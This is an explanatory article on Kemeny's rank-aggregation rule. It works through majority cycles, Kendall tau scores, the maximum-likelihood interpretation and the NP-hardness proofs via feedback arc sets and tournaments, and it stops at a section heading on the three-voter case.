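# Computing the ranking that best fits majority preferences: why it is NP-hard and why simpler rules are used

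## What does it mean for a ranking to fit the majorities best?

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same candidates into one. The rankings may be ballots in an election, a jury's placings in a sports competition or the results that different search engines return for one query, but the literature always calls the rankers voters and the ranked items candidates. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, includes many rules for this task. Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, selects the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs of candidates, summed over all voters. Theorists regard it highly, but computing its result is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is both always right and fast when there are many candidates. Most elections, competitions and software systems use simpler rules.

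In what follows, m is the number of candidates and n the number of voters.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Candidate A beats candidate B in a pairwise majority vote if more voters rank A above B than the reverse. The difference between the two counts is the margin. With only two candidates, the majority determines the ranking. For larger fields, the Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that a candidate who beats every other candidate should come first. Such a candidate is called a Condorcet winner, and the requirement that this candidate come first is called the Condorcet criterion.

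There may be no such candidate. Suppose that, of 21 voters, nine rank A first, B second and C third (ABC for short), eight rank BCA, and four rank CAB. A beats B by 13 votes to 8, a margin of 5. B beats C by 17 to 4, a margin of 13. C beats A by 12 to 9, a margin of 3. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Every possible ranking therefore contradicts at least one majority. ABC puts A above C, although 12 of the 21 voters prefer C to A. BCA and CAB also contradict one majority each, and the other three rankings contradict two each.

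No ranking agrees with all the majorities here, so the best option is one that departs from them as little as possible. Finding it requires a way to measure how far a ranking departs from the majorities.

### Counting disagreements

Kemeny's measure starts from individual voters and uses the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of candidate pairs that two rankings order differently. ABC and BCA both put B above C but disagree about A and B and about A and C, so the distance between them is 2. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, call this the "bubble sort" distance, after a simple sorting procedure, because it is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Moving A from the top of ABC to the bottom takes two swaps, from ABC to BAC to BCA.

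The Kemeny score of a ranking is the sum of its Kendall tau distances to all the voters' rankings, and a Kemeny ranking is one with the lowest possible score. In the example, ABC has a score of 24, because the nine ABC voters contribute 0 each and the eight BCA voters and four CAB voters contribute 2 each. Some papers, such as *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2023), use the average distance instead of the sum. Dividing every score by n does not change their order.

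Three candidates allow only six rankings, so a complete list is short:

| Ranking | Majorities it overrides | Margin cost | Kemeny score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | C over A | 3 | 24 |
| BCA | A over B | 5 | 26 |
| BAC | A over B, C over A | 8 | 29 |
| CAB | B over C | 13 | 34 |
| ACB | C over A, B over C | 16 | 37 |
| CBA | A over B, B over C | 18 | 39 |

ABC is the only Kemeny ranking here, but ties can occur. If three voters rank ABC, BCA and CAB respectively, each of these rankings has a score of 4 and is a Kemeny ranking.

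The two right-hand columns differ by 21 in every row, and the reason is general. Consider a single pair in which the majority prefers a to b. A ranking that sides with the majority on this pair disagrees with the voters in the minority. A ranking that sides with the minority disagrees with the voters in the majority, and their number is the size of the minority plus the margin. Every ranking therefore pays at least the size of the minority on every pair, and it pays the margin on top for each majority it overrides. Summing over all pairs gives the identity that Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, uses to restate the rule:

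Kemeny score = (sum of the minorities over all pairs) + (sum of the margins of the overridden majorities)

The first term depends only on the votes. Here it is 8 + 4 + 9 = 21, which equals the number of voters because each voter contradicts exactly one of the three majorities. The second term is the margin cost. Since the first term is the same for every ranking, the ranking with the lowest margin cost also has the lowest Kemeny score. Kemeny's method, which he described as finding the ranking closest to the voters, therefore also finds the ranking that overrides majorities with the smallest total margin.

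This second form shows that the individual ballots no longer matter once the margins are known. *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking* (Ali and Meila, 2011) describes the table of pairwise vote shares as a lossy compression of the votes, because the ballots cannot in general be reconstructed from it, but it is enough to determine the Kemeny ranking. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes no margin, so the result stays the same. A million ballots over five candidates reduce to ten margins, and the difficulty of the problem comes almost entirely from the number of candidates.

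In a three-way cycle, any ranking must override at least one majority, and the best ranking overrides only the weakest, here C's margin of 3 over A. Condorcet knew this. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, goes through Condorcet's own example, in which 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18 and c to a by 35 to 25. The cycle runs in the same direction as in the 21-voter case, but its weakest majority is a over b, so the best ranking is b, c, a.

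Condorcet went wrong with more than three candidates. One way to go wrong is to treat cycles separately when they share a majority. Suppose that among four candidates A beats B by 5, B beats both C and D by 7, C and D each beat A by 3, and C beats D by 1. (Some set of votes produces these margins, since all of them are odd.) A, B and C form a cycle, and so do A, B and D. Overriding the weakest majority in each means placing A above both C and D, which overrides margins totaling 3 + 3 = 6. But both cycles include A's majority over B, so the ranking BCDA resolves them by overriding that majority alone, for a total of only 5, even though it is not the weakest in either cycle. The majorities to override therefore have to be chosen together, and the number of possible rankings grows from 6 for three candidates to 3,628,800 for ten and about 2.4 billion billion for twenty.

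### What a Kemeny ranking guarantees

When there is a Condorcet winner, a Kemeny ranking always puts that candidate first. Young proves this in a few lines. If x beats every other candidate but a ranking puts some candidate y directly above x, swapping the two lowers the score by x's margin over y, because no other pair changes order. The original ranking therefore did not have the lowest possible score.

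The same idea proves a stronger guarantee, the extended Condorcet criterion, which Dwork and colleagues credit to the economist Michel Truchon. It says that if every member of one group beats every candidate outside it, the whole group must rank above the rest. Suppose a Kemeny ranking broke this requirement by placing some outsider d above some group member c. Take the closest such pair. Any candidate e between them would form an even closer offending pair, with d if e is in the group and with c if e is not. So d and c must be adjacent. Since the majority prefers c, swapping them would lower the score, which is impossible for a Kemeny ranking.

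A fourth candidate illustrates the criterion. Suppose the 21 voters keep their opinions of A, B and C, and 11 of them rank a new candidate, D, last while the other 10 rank D first. There is no Condorcet winner, but A, B and C each beat D by one vote, so every Kemeny ranking puts D last. This is true even though D has the most first places and would win a contest that counted only those. The other three are ordered as before, which gives ABCD.

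Dwork and colleagues wanted the extended criterion for combining search engine results. They treat a spam page as one that ranks undeservedly high in some engines, and assume that a majority of engines still rank good pages above it. Any combined list that meets the extended criterion then ranks the spam below the good pages.

The guarantee is much weaker than having the lowest score. Both proofs use only the fact that no swap of neighbours improves the ranking, and a ranking can pass that test and still be poor. In the 21-voter example, C beats A and A beats B, so swapping either pair of neighbours in CAB makes it worse. Yet CAB scores 34 against 24 for ABC, because it ranks C first and B last although B beats C by 13. The extended criterion does not rule out CAB either, because the only group that beats everyone outside it is the full set of three.

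### The likeliest true order

So far, "best" has meant a compromise among opinions that all deserve consideration. Condorcet instead thought of voters as people trying to find out what is true, or what serves society best, and sometimes making mistakes. Young illustrates this with a vote on three policies against crime, in which everyone wants the policy that cuts crime most per dollar and people disagree only about which one does.

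Suppose 100 voters choose between two options, and each voter has a 0.6 probability of picking the better one, independently of the others. A vote of 55 to 45 is then about 58 times as likely if the majority is right as if it is wrong.

For more candidates, suppose that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that all these judgments are independent. The 21 voters make 63 pairwise judgments. If the true order is ABC, 39 of them are correct and 24 are errors, so the probability of these votes is p³⁹(1 − p)²⁴. If the true order is BCA, there are 26 errors. The number of errors under a supposed true order is its Kemeny score. For any such p, fewer errors mean a higher probability, so the Kemeny ranking is the order that makes the observed votes most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. With p = 0.6, the votes are 2.25 times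 as probable under ABC as under BCA, and about 440 times as probable as under CBA. Condorcet solved the case of three candidates, and Young worked out the general case two centuries later.

The assumptions are strong. A voter who judged three pairs independently with p = 0.6 would end up with a circular opinion 24 percent of the time, which real ballots do not allow. Keeping only the voters whose judgments form a ranking fixes this. The probability of each ranking then depends only on its Kendall tau distance from the true order and shrinks by the same factor with each additional step. This is Mallows' model, and as Ali and Meila note, its most likely central ranking is again the Kemeny ranking. Dependence between voters is harder to handle. People who read the same newspapers make the same mistakes, so 21 votes carry less information than the calculation assumes. Unequal competence is easy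 to include by giving each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), so that someone who is right 90 percent of the time counts about 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60 percent of the time.

The most likely ranking need not begin with the candidate most likely to be best, as Young (1988) argues against Condorcet in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*. The 21 votes are an example. Suppose that all six orders were equally probable before the vote. The chance that A is truly best is then the sum of the probabilities of ABC and ACB, and likewise for B and C. With p = 0.6, A has a 63 percent chance and B has 36. With p = 0.52, when voters are barely more accurate than a coin toss, B leads by 42 percent to 37, although ABC is still the most likely order. B gains because both rankings that start with B fit the votes fairly well, with scores of 26 and 29, whereas A has one excellent ranking and one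 bad one. Borda's rule, which gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks that candidate above another, also puts B first, with 25 points to A's 22. The statistical case for Kemeny's rule is therefore weaker for someone who wants only the best candidate from very unreliable voters than for someone who wants a whole ranking.

### Other readings of "best"

Kemeny also considered minimising the sum of the squared distances, which corresponds to the mean of a set of numbers, as the plain sum corresponds to the median. He left the choice open. Young argues for the median with an example of 41 voters: 21 rank abc, 5 rank bca, 4 rank cab and 11 rank cba. An outright majority has the ranking abc, yet the sum of squares is smaller for bac (106) than for abc (135), because squaring gives much more weight to the 11 voters whose ranking is farthest from abc. Those voters rank c first, but their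 disagreement with the majority about c increases the weight of their preference for b over a.

Three other rules also start from the majorities. Slater's rule picks the ranking that overrides the fewest majorities, regardless of their margins. In the 21-voter example, ABC, BCA and CAB tie because each overrides one majority. Dodgson's rule, proposed by the mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. In the example, A needs two swaps. Young's rule elects the candidate who can become a Condorcet winner with the fewest voters removed, and A needs four removed.

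### The vocabulary of hard problems

One small table was enough to check all six rankings. Twenty candidates have far too many possible rankings to check this way, and computer scientists have precise terms for asking whether a faster method exists.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or cube. Counting the margins takes polynomial time. With 1,000 voters and 50 candidates, it requires 1,225,000 comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Trying every ranking takes more than polynomial time, and 50 candidates already have about 3 × 10^64 rankings. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly on every input.

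NP is a wider class, containing the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof may take to find. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anybody can check the friendships in a given list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than going through all the groups. Whether some ranking has a Kemeny score of at most b is a question of the same form. For the 21 voters and b = 24, the answer is yes, and the ranking ABC is a proof that a computer can check quickly by adding up its score.

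A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. If the friend-group problem reduces to the Kemeny score problem, a fast method for the second would also give a fast method for the first. To show that a new problem is hard, one must therefore reduce a known hard problem to it. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Fortnow puts the number of known NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. Because they all reduce to one another, either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

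The Kemeny score question, which has a yes-or-no answer, is NP-complete. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore NP-hard, because anyone who had the ranking could answer the question by adding up its score and comparing it with b.

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. This is the question of whether P equals NP, which was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. He firmly believes that the two classes differ, as most specialists do. He also cautions that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that if the classes differ, existing software may still work well on the instances people care about. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs of each size, so it does not imply that the best ranking is hard to compute for any particular election.

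The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. One problem in coNP is deciding whether a given ranking, such as ABC, is a Kemeny ranking. If it is not, a single ranking with a lower score proves it. If it is, there is no obvious short proof, and the straightforward way to be sure is to rule out every other ranking.

Some questions about Kemeny's rule seem to fit neither class. One is whether A comes first in some Kemeny ranking. A ranking with A on top doesn't settle this unless one also knows that no other ranking does better. But if a machine could answer any question in NP instantly, a batch of questions written in advance would be enough. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) uses such a batch in its proof for this problem. For every b from 0 up to the highest conceivable score, the batch contains two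 questions: whether some ranking has a score of at most b, and whether some ranking with A on top does. In the 21-voter example, b runs from 0 to 63, which makes 128 questions. Both series of answers change from no to yes at 24, so A can come first. For B, the second series would change only at 26, so B cannot come first.

Theta-2-p is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time with one batch of questions to an NP solver, all chosen before any are answered. It contains NP and coNP, since one question is enough to solve any problem in either class. Most theorists believe that it also contains problems outside both, and if they are right, its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

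## Why is finding the best ranking NP-hard?

The Kemeny score problem is to decide whether some ranking has a Kemeny score of at most a given number k. It is in NP because adding up a given ranking's score is quick. Proving that it is also NP-hard requires a reduction that turns every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an election. A suitable problem concerns directed graphs, which are sets of points with arrows between them. Solving it is nearly the same task as computing a Kemeny ranking.

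### Majorities as arrows

The majority graph has a point for each candidate and, for each pair that does not tie, an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the margin. If a ranking is written as a column with the best candidate on top, the majorities it respects point down and those it overrides point up, so its margin cost is the total weight of the upward arrows. Reversing the upward arrows makes every arrow point down, so no cycle remains. The majorities that any ranking overrides therefore form what graph theorists call a feedback arc set, a set of arrows whose reversal leaves no cycles.

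The converse also holds. Suppose that reversing a certain set of arrows leaves the graph without cycles. Then some candidate has no incoming arrow, because otherwise one could keep walking backwards along the arrows and, with finitely many candidates, would eventually return to one already passed, which would close a cycle. Placing the candidate without incoming arrows at the top, deleting it from the graph and repeating with the rest gives a ranking that overrides no majority outside the set. The weight of the lightest feedback arc set therefore equals the lowest possible margin cost, and Peters treats the two problems as one. In the 21-voter example, the lightest feedback arc set is the single arrow from C to A.

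Some definitions, such as the one in MathWorld's *Feedback Arc Set Problem*, are based on removing arrows instead of reversing them, but the smallest number of arrows is the same. After removing arrows to eliminate all cycles, one can rank the points so that the remaining arrows all point down, then put back the removed arrows, reversing those that point up.

### Where the hardness comes from

The feedback arc set problem is NP-complete even without weights, when the task is only to reverse as few arrows as possible. Richard Karp proved this in 1972 in *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*. According to Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, that paper was the first to show how widely NP-completeness applies.

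Karp's argument starts from an equivalent form of the friend-group problem. Finding 300 mutual friends among N Facebook users is the same as choosing N − 300 users to leave out so that every pair of strangers includes at least one user who is left out. Karp's graph has two points for each user x, x-in and x-out, and x's own arrow runs from x-in to x-out. For every pair of strangers x and y, one arrow runs from x-out to y-in and another from y-out to x-in. Each pair of strangers therefore produces a cycle, from x-in to x-out to y-in to y-out and back to x-in.

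Leaving out a user corresponds to removing that user's own arrow. Every cycle runs through the own arrows of two strangers in succession, so leaving out one user from each pair of strangers breaks all the cycles. Removing an arrow between two users is never better than removing a user's own arrow, because any cycle that goes from x-out to y-in must continue along y's own arrow. Removing N − 300 arrows is therefore enough exactly when there are 300 mutual friends, so a fast method for feedback arc sets would also find the friends.

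### Two voters for every arrow

The remaining step is to turn any directed graph into an election. The graph may contain cycles, although no single voter's ranking can. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that individual rankings can still combine to produce any pattern of majorities.

The construction uses two voters for each arrow. For an arrow from u to v, one voter ranks u first, v second and then the remaining candidates in some order. The other voter ranks the remaining candidates first, in the reverse order, then u, then v. Both voters prefer u to v, which gives that pair a margin of 2. They disagree about every other pair, so those votes cancel.

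Take four candidates and the arrows a to b, b to c, c to a, c to d and d to a. The ten voters are:

| Arrow | One voter | The other voter |
|---|---|---|
| a to b | a b c d | d c a b |
| b to c | b c a d | d a b c |
| c to a | c a b d | d b c a |
| c to d | c d a b | b a c d |
| d to a | d a b c | c b d a |

Each of the five pairs joined by an arrow splits 6 to 4. The pair b and d has no arrow and ties 5 to 5. The minorities add up to 5 × 4 + 5 = 25, so no ranking can score less than 25. Each majority that a ranking overrides adds its margin of 2 to the score.

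The graph has two cycles, a-b-c-a and a-b-c-d-a, and both use the arrow from a to b. Reversing that arrow removes both cycles and leaves the order b, c, d, a, which scores 27. Reversing the arrow from b to c does the same and gives c, d, a, b. No ranking scores 25, because the cycles prevent any ranking from agreeing with every majority, and a ranking that overrides two majorities scores 29. So a ranking with a score of at most 27 exists exactly when reversing one arrow is enough to remove the cycles.

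The same calculation works for any graph. With q arrows, each arrow's pair has a minority of q − 1 and every other pair ties at q, so:

Kemeny score = q × (m(m − 1)/2 − 1) + 2 × (number of overridden arrows)

We can test whether r reversals are enough by setting k to the first term plus 2r. A graph with at most one arrow per pair needs at most m(m − 1) voters, so a computer can write out the ballots in polynomial time. If a graph has arrows in both directions between two points, we can delete both beforehand, because exactly one of them has to be removed anyway. *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments* (Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo, 2007) uses this simplification in its proof.

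Together, the two reductions turn a question about friends into a question about votes. Suppose that P and Q are friends and R is a stranger to both. The graph has six points and seven arrows, which gives an election with 6 candidates and 14 voters, and a constant of 98 in every ranking's score. There is a pair of friends if and only if some ranking scores at most 100. Asking whether 300 of several thousand users are all friends with one another produces an enormous election, but its size grows only polynomially, so a fast method for Kemeny's rule would also answer that question quickly.

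Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick are usually credited with showing that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989). They also showed that it is NP-hard to determine whether a candidate wins under Dodgson's rule.

### Why cycles cause the difficulty

Without majority cycles, a Kemeny ranking lists the candidates in majority order. Zwicker, in *Cycles and Intractability in Social Choice Theory*, makes the role of cycles more precise by splitting the margins into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. A candidate's score is the sum of its margins against all the others, counting defeats as negative, divided by m. In the 21-voter example, A scores (5 − 3)/3 = 2/3, B scores (13 − 5)/3 = 8/3 and C scores (3 − 13)/3 = −10/3. If the margins were just the differences between these scores, B would beat A by 2, B would beat C by 6 and A would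 beat C by 4. Subtracting these from the actual margins leaves the cyclic part, which is 7 for A over B, 7 for B over C and 7 for C over A.

When the cyclic part is zero, the Kemeny ranking is the order of the scores, which is Borda's ranking and is easy to compute. The hardness therefore comes from the cyclic part. Zwicker confirms this with a family of rules in which ballots and outcomes each sort the candidates into a fixed number of levels. The cyclic part is always zero if the ballots have only two levels, as in approval voting, and it doesn't affect the result if the outcome has only two. When both have three or more levels, the problem is NP-hard.

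### Odd electorates and Slater's rule

McGarvey's construction always produces an even number of voters, so the proof does not cover elections with an odd number. In the construction, pairs without an arrow tie. With an odd number of voters, no pair can tie, because the two counts add up to an odd number. The majority graph is then a tournament, which has exactly one arrow between every two points, like the results of a round-robin competition without draws.

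A small repair is enough for Kemeny's rule. In the ten-voter example, casting each ballot four times raises the margins to 8 and the constant to 100. We then add a forty-first voter with any ranking, who breaks the tie between b and d but adds at most 6 to any ranking's score, one for each pair. The best rankings override one majority and score at most 100 + 8 + 6 = 114, while any ranking that overrides two scores at least 116. Asking whether some ranking scores at most k = 114 therefore still gives the right answer.

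The repair works because the margins that matter are far larger than the one that does not. It does not help when there are only three or five voters, because their margins are always small, or when the rule ignores margins. Slater's rule ignores them because it picks the ranking that overrides the fewest majorities. Conitzer (2005) describes it in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* as arguably the most straightforward way to deal with majority cycles.

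Ignoring margins can move a candidate from first place to last. In the earlier example with four candidates, BCDA was the best ranking. If A's margin over B rises from 5 to 7, overriding A's victory over B still removes all the cycles, so the only Slater ranking is BCDA. Kemeny's rule now picks ABCD, because the narrow victories of C and D over A have margins that add up to 6, which is less than 7.

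Kemeny's and Slater's rules agree when all margins are equal, and any tournament can arise from an election in which every margin is 1. The construction starts with one voter, who can have any ranking and who gives every pair a margin of 1. For each arrow this voter gets wrong, we add McGarvey's two voters, which changes the arrow's margin from −1 to 1. For the cycle a to b, b to c, c to a, a starting voter with the ranking abc gets only the last arrow wrong, and the two added voters are cab and bca. If computing a smallest feedback arc set is NP-hard for tournaments, then Slater's rule is NP-hard even without ties, and Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even when every majority wins by a single vote.

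### From a conjecture to a proof

Restricting the inputs can make a hard problem easy, so it was not obvious that the ranking problem would be hard for tournaments. For example, Bang-Jensen and Thomassen noted that finding a round trip that visits every point of a directed graph exactly once is NP-complete in general but easy for tournaments. In 1992, they proved that finding the fewest points to remove to destroy all cycles remains NP-complete in tournaments, and conjectured the same for finding the fewest arrows to reverse. The conjecture stayed open for more than a decade.

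It is difficult to extend the hardness result from general graphs to tournaments because a general graph can have many pairs of points with no arrow between them. The general feedback arc set problem is NP-hard even if no point has more than three incoming and three outgoing arrows. A graph of this kind with 100 points has at most 300 arrows, so at least 4,650 of its 4,950 pairs need a new arrow before it becomes a tournament. The new arrows create cycles of their own, which can easily obscure the effect of the original cycles.

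In 2005 Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman found a way to add the missing arrows at random without obscuring the original ones. Ailon and Alon (2005) explain it informally in *Hardness of Fully Dense Problems*. The method replaces each point with a group of s copies, and each arrow with arrows from every copy of its start to every copy of its end. Each original arrow now counts s² times, and the smallest feedback arc set is exactly s² times as large as before. The direction of each missing arrow is then chosen by a coin flip. Any ranking agrees with roughly half of the random arrows, so the number that must be reversed is nearly the same for every ranking. As s grows, the differences in this number between rankings grow more slowly than s², so one can still work out the smallest number of original arrows to reverse.

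Because the reduction used coin flips, it showed only that a fast algorithm for tournaments would give a fast algorithm with a small chance of error for every problem in NP. This is not quite a proof of NP-hardness.

*Ranking tournaments* (Alon, 2006) replaces the coins with a fixed pattern that behaves like them. The points are numbered from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. An arrow goes from i to j if i − j leaves the same remainder on division by p as a square number that is not a multiple of p. For p = 7 these remainders are 1, 2 and 4, so 0 beats 3, 5 and 6 and loses to 1, 2 and 4. For any two points i and j, exactly one of i − j and j − i meets the condition, so the graph is a tournament.

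Between any two separate groups of x and y points in the pattern, the arrows in one direction outnumber those in the other by at most √(xyp). With about 100,000 points in all and two groups of 10,000, that is at most 3.2 million out of 100 million arrows. Alon deduced that every ranking contradicts the same number of fixed arrows, up to an error of about p^1.5 times a logarithm. Replacing each of the original graph's u points with u⁴ copies turns one original arrow into u⁸ arrows, whereas the error grows only like u^7.5 times a logarithm. For large u the error is therefore smaller than the contribution of a single original arrow, which proves the conjecture. Charbit and colleagues independently found a similar proof, which sets the directions by whether two sets share an even or an odd number of elements. Alon had submitted his paper six months earlier.

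### Blocks of similar candidates

Conitzer proved the same theorem using sets of similar candidates instead of imitating randomness. A set of candidates is similar if every candidate outside it either beats all its members or loses to all of them. Voters need not see the members as similar, because the definition depends only on majority preferences.

Some Slater ranking always keeps such a set together as a block. Suppose a ranking splits the set into an upper and a lower piece with outsiders between them. Each outsider either beats every member of the set or loses to every member. If at least half of the outsiders between the pieces beat the set, moving the upper piece down to join the lower one brings at least as many pairs into line with the majority as it puts out of line. Otherwise, the same is true of moving the lower piece up. For example, in the ranking s, x, y, z, t, where s and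 t are similar, x and y beat both of them, and z loses to both, moving s down next to t corrects its pairs with x and y and spoils its pair with z. Repeating such moves joins all the pieces without making the ranking worse.

A block therefore acts as a single heavy candidate. With M members in each block, the order of two blocks affects M² pairs, the order of a block and a single candidate affects M, and the order of two single candidates affects one. Blocks thus reproduce the effect of unequal weights, even though every arrow in a tournament counts the same. If M is large enough, the order of the blocks takes priority in the best ranking, followed by the places of the single candidates among the blocks. The order of the single candidates among themselves hardly matters.

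Conitzer used these three levels to encode maximum satisfiability, an NP-complete problem about true-or-false variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies at least a given number of conditions from a list, such as "x is true or y is false". The construction has six blocks for each variable, T, F, a, b, d and e. T beats F, F beats a, and a beats T, so any ranking must contradict at least one of these three majorities. T, F and a all beat b, d and e, which have the fixed order b, d, e. Three orders of T, F and a are equally good: TFa, FaT and aTF. If T comes first, the variable is true, and if F comes first, it is false.

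Each condition becomes a single candidate. If the condition contains "x is true", the candidate loses to x's blocks T, d and e and beats F, a and b. If it contains "x is false", T and F swap roles. If x does not occur in the condition, the candidate loses to b, d and e and beats T, F and a. Placing the candidate above or below all six blocks of a variable agrees with three of the six majorities. Only one position does better. If the condition contains "x is true" and x is true, T comes first and the candidate can go directly below it. There it agrees with the majorities against T, F, a and b and disagrees only with those against d and e, which gains M pairs.

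A candidate can stand in only one place, so it gains M pairs whether one part of its condition is true or several, and none if no part is true. The best Slater ranking therefore satisfies as many conditions as possible, and a fast algorithm for finding it would also solve maximum satisfiability quickly.

Conitzer developed the blocks mainly to compute Slater rankings faster. One can rank the members of a block separately and treat the block as one weighted candidate in the rest of the problem. In simulations with 191 voters who ranked candidates by their distance on two political issues, this made an exhaustive search much faster. With one issue or ten, it solved every instance immediately. The same shortcut works for Kemeny's rule only if all members of the block receive the same number of votes against each outsider, which Conitzer notes happens much less often.

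### What NP-hardness does and does not assert

The theorem rules out a polynomial-time method for all elections only if P ≠ NP and the number of candidates can grow. The proofs encode a hard problem in the majority preferences between pairs of candidates, so larger instances of that problem need more candidates. If the number of candidates is fixed, comparing every ranking takes polynomial time, however many people vote.

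The proofs also use unusual elections. McGarvey's voters come in pairs who disagree on the order of every two candidates except one pair, and Conitzer's candidates come in large blocks with carefully chosen majorities. So the proofs show that hard elections exist, but not that they are common.

A problem can also be easy to approximate even though finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. For tournaments, *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives polynomial-time algorithms that come within any fixed percentage of the optimum, though smaller percentages take longer. Alon's paper shows that, for a tournament with m points, a computer can find the smallest number of arrow reversals to within any fixed fraction of m² in polynomial time, but getting within m^1.99 is NP-hard.

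The theory also does not explain how well quick methods do on ordinary inputs. Karp (2010), introducing a reprint of *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalled that in the mid-1970s he had tried to explain why simple methods so often come close to the optimum on NP-hard problems by analysing their performance on random inputs. The mathematics worked, but the results had little influence because nobody could show that the random inputs resembled those found in practice. He wrote that the success of many such methods was still a mystery.

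## How many voters does it take to make the problem hard?

The proofs so far need many candidates and can need even more voters, up to m(m − 1) in McGarvey's construction. Real problems often have many candidates but few voters. In Web search, as Dwork and colleagues pointed out, the candidates are pages and the voters are search engines. They counted at least 24 general-purpose engines in February 2001. A panel of three or five judges ranking a long list of entrants has even fewer voters. If Kemeny's rule were easy to compute for a small fixed number of voters, its hardness in general would hardly matter for such uses.

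The problem might have been easier with few voters, because a few voters cannot produce every majority graph. With 19 candidates there are 2^171 possible tournaments (majority graphs without ties), or about 3.0 × 10^51, but three voters can fill in their ballots in only (19!)³ ways, or about 1.8 × 10^51, so some of these tournaments never arise from three voters. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number of Voters*, used a computer search to study smaller cases. Three voters can produce every tournament with up to seven candidates, but they cannot produce 96 of the 6,880 structurally different tournaments with eight. Five voters can produce every tournament with up to ten. No fixed number of voters is enough for every number of candidates m, since the number needed grows in proportion to m/log m. A hardness proof for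 three voters can therefore use only majority graphs that three voters can produce.

### One voter, two voters, and two more

With one voter, that voter's own ranking has a Kemeny score of 0. With two voters, every pair they disagree about adds 1 to the score of any ranking. A ranking is therefore best if it keeps every preference the two voters share, as both ballots do. For example, the ballots abcd and cadb agree only that a is above b and d, and that c is above d. Both ballots score 3, and so does the compromise acbd. Two voters cannot create a majority cycle, because a majority of two is unanimous, but three voters can, with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB.

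If the problem is hard for n voters, it is also hard for n + 2. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings doesn't change which rankings are best, so a fast method for n + 2 voters would also solve the problem for n. Proving the problem hard for one even number of voters therefore proves it hard for every larger even number, and the same holds for odd numbers.

### Four voters

Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard for four voters, and hence for every larger even number. Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng corrected a small error in the proof in 2009, and Bachmeier and colleagues later gave a short explanation of why it works.

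Two voters can produce many arrows at once if the arrows form separate stars, where a star is one point with arrows to several others or from several others. One voter lists the stars one after another, each in an order that follows its arrows. The other voter lists the stars in the opposite order and, within each star, reverses the order of the points that have no arrow between them. The two voters then agree on the arrows, and their preferences cancel on every other pair.

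Most graphs do not split into two sets of separate stars, but they do after a new point is added in the middle of every arrow, so that a → b becomes a → x → b. Any cycle that used the arrow from a to b now uses both halves, so reversing one half has the same effect as reversing the whole arrow, and the smallest feedback arc set keeps its size. The first halves form separate stars, one around each original point, and so do the second halves. Two voters can therefore produce all the first halves, and two more can produce all the second halves.

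For the cycle a → b → c → a, with new points x, y and z, the four ballots are:

| Arrows produced | Two ballots | Preferences they share |
|---|---|---|
| First halves | a x b y c z and c z b y a x | a above x, b above y, c above z |
| Second halves | z a x b y c and y c x b z a | x above b, y above c, z above a |

Together they create the cycle a, x, b, y, c, z, in which each candidate beats the next by 3 to 1. The other nine pairs tie. One reversal is enough to remove the cycle, as in the original triangle.

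The construction depends on those ties, which cannot occur with an odd number of voters, so it does not show whether the problem is hard for three, five or seven voters.

### Seven voters

Seven was the first odd number of voters for which the problem was proved NP-hard. Bachmeier and colleagues proved this by showing that seven voters can produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments, which have six blocks of candidates for each variable and one candidate for each condition. *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters* (Peters, 2016), a conference poster, lists the ballots.

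One voter ranks all the blocks, variable by variable, and then all the conditions. This gives every pair a margin of 1, though many of the margins point the wrong way. The other six voters work in pairs to correct these, as in McGarvey's construction, but each pair of voters corrects many arrows at once. One pair of voters moves all the conditions above three of the six blocks of every variable. The remaining four voters close the three-way cycle among each variable's blocks and make the exceptions for variables that occur in a condition. Their corrections form separate stars if each variable occurs in only a few conditions. We can assume this because satisfiability stays hard even when each variable occurs exactly three times.

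Only the cases of three and five voters remained open. Improving the same construction looked unpromising, because three voters cannot produce Conitzer's tournament for some sets of conditions, even small ones.

### Three voters: from cuts to rankings

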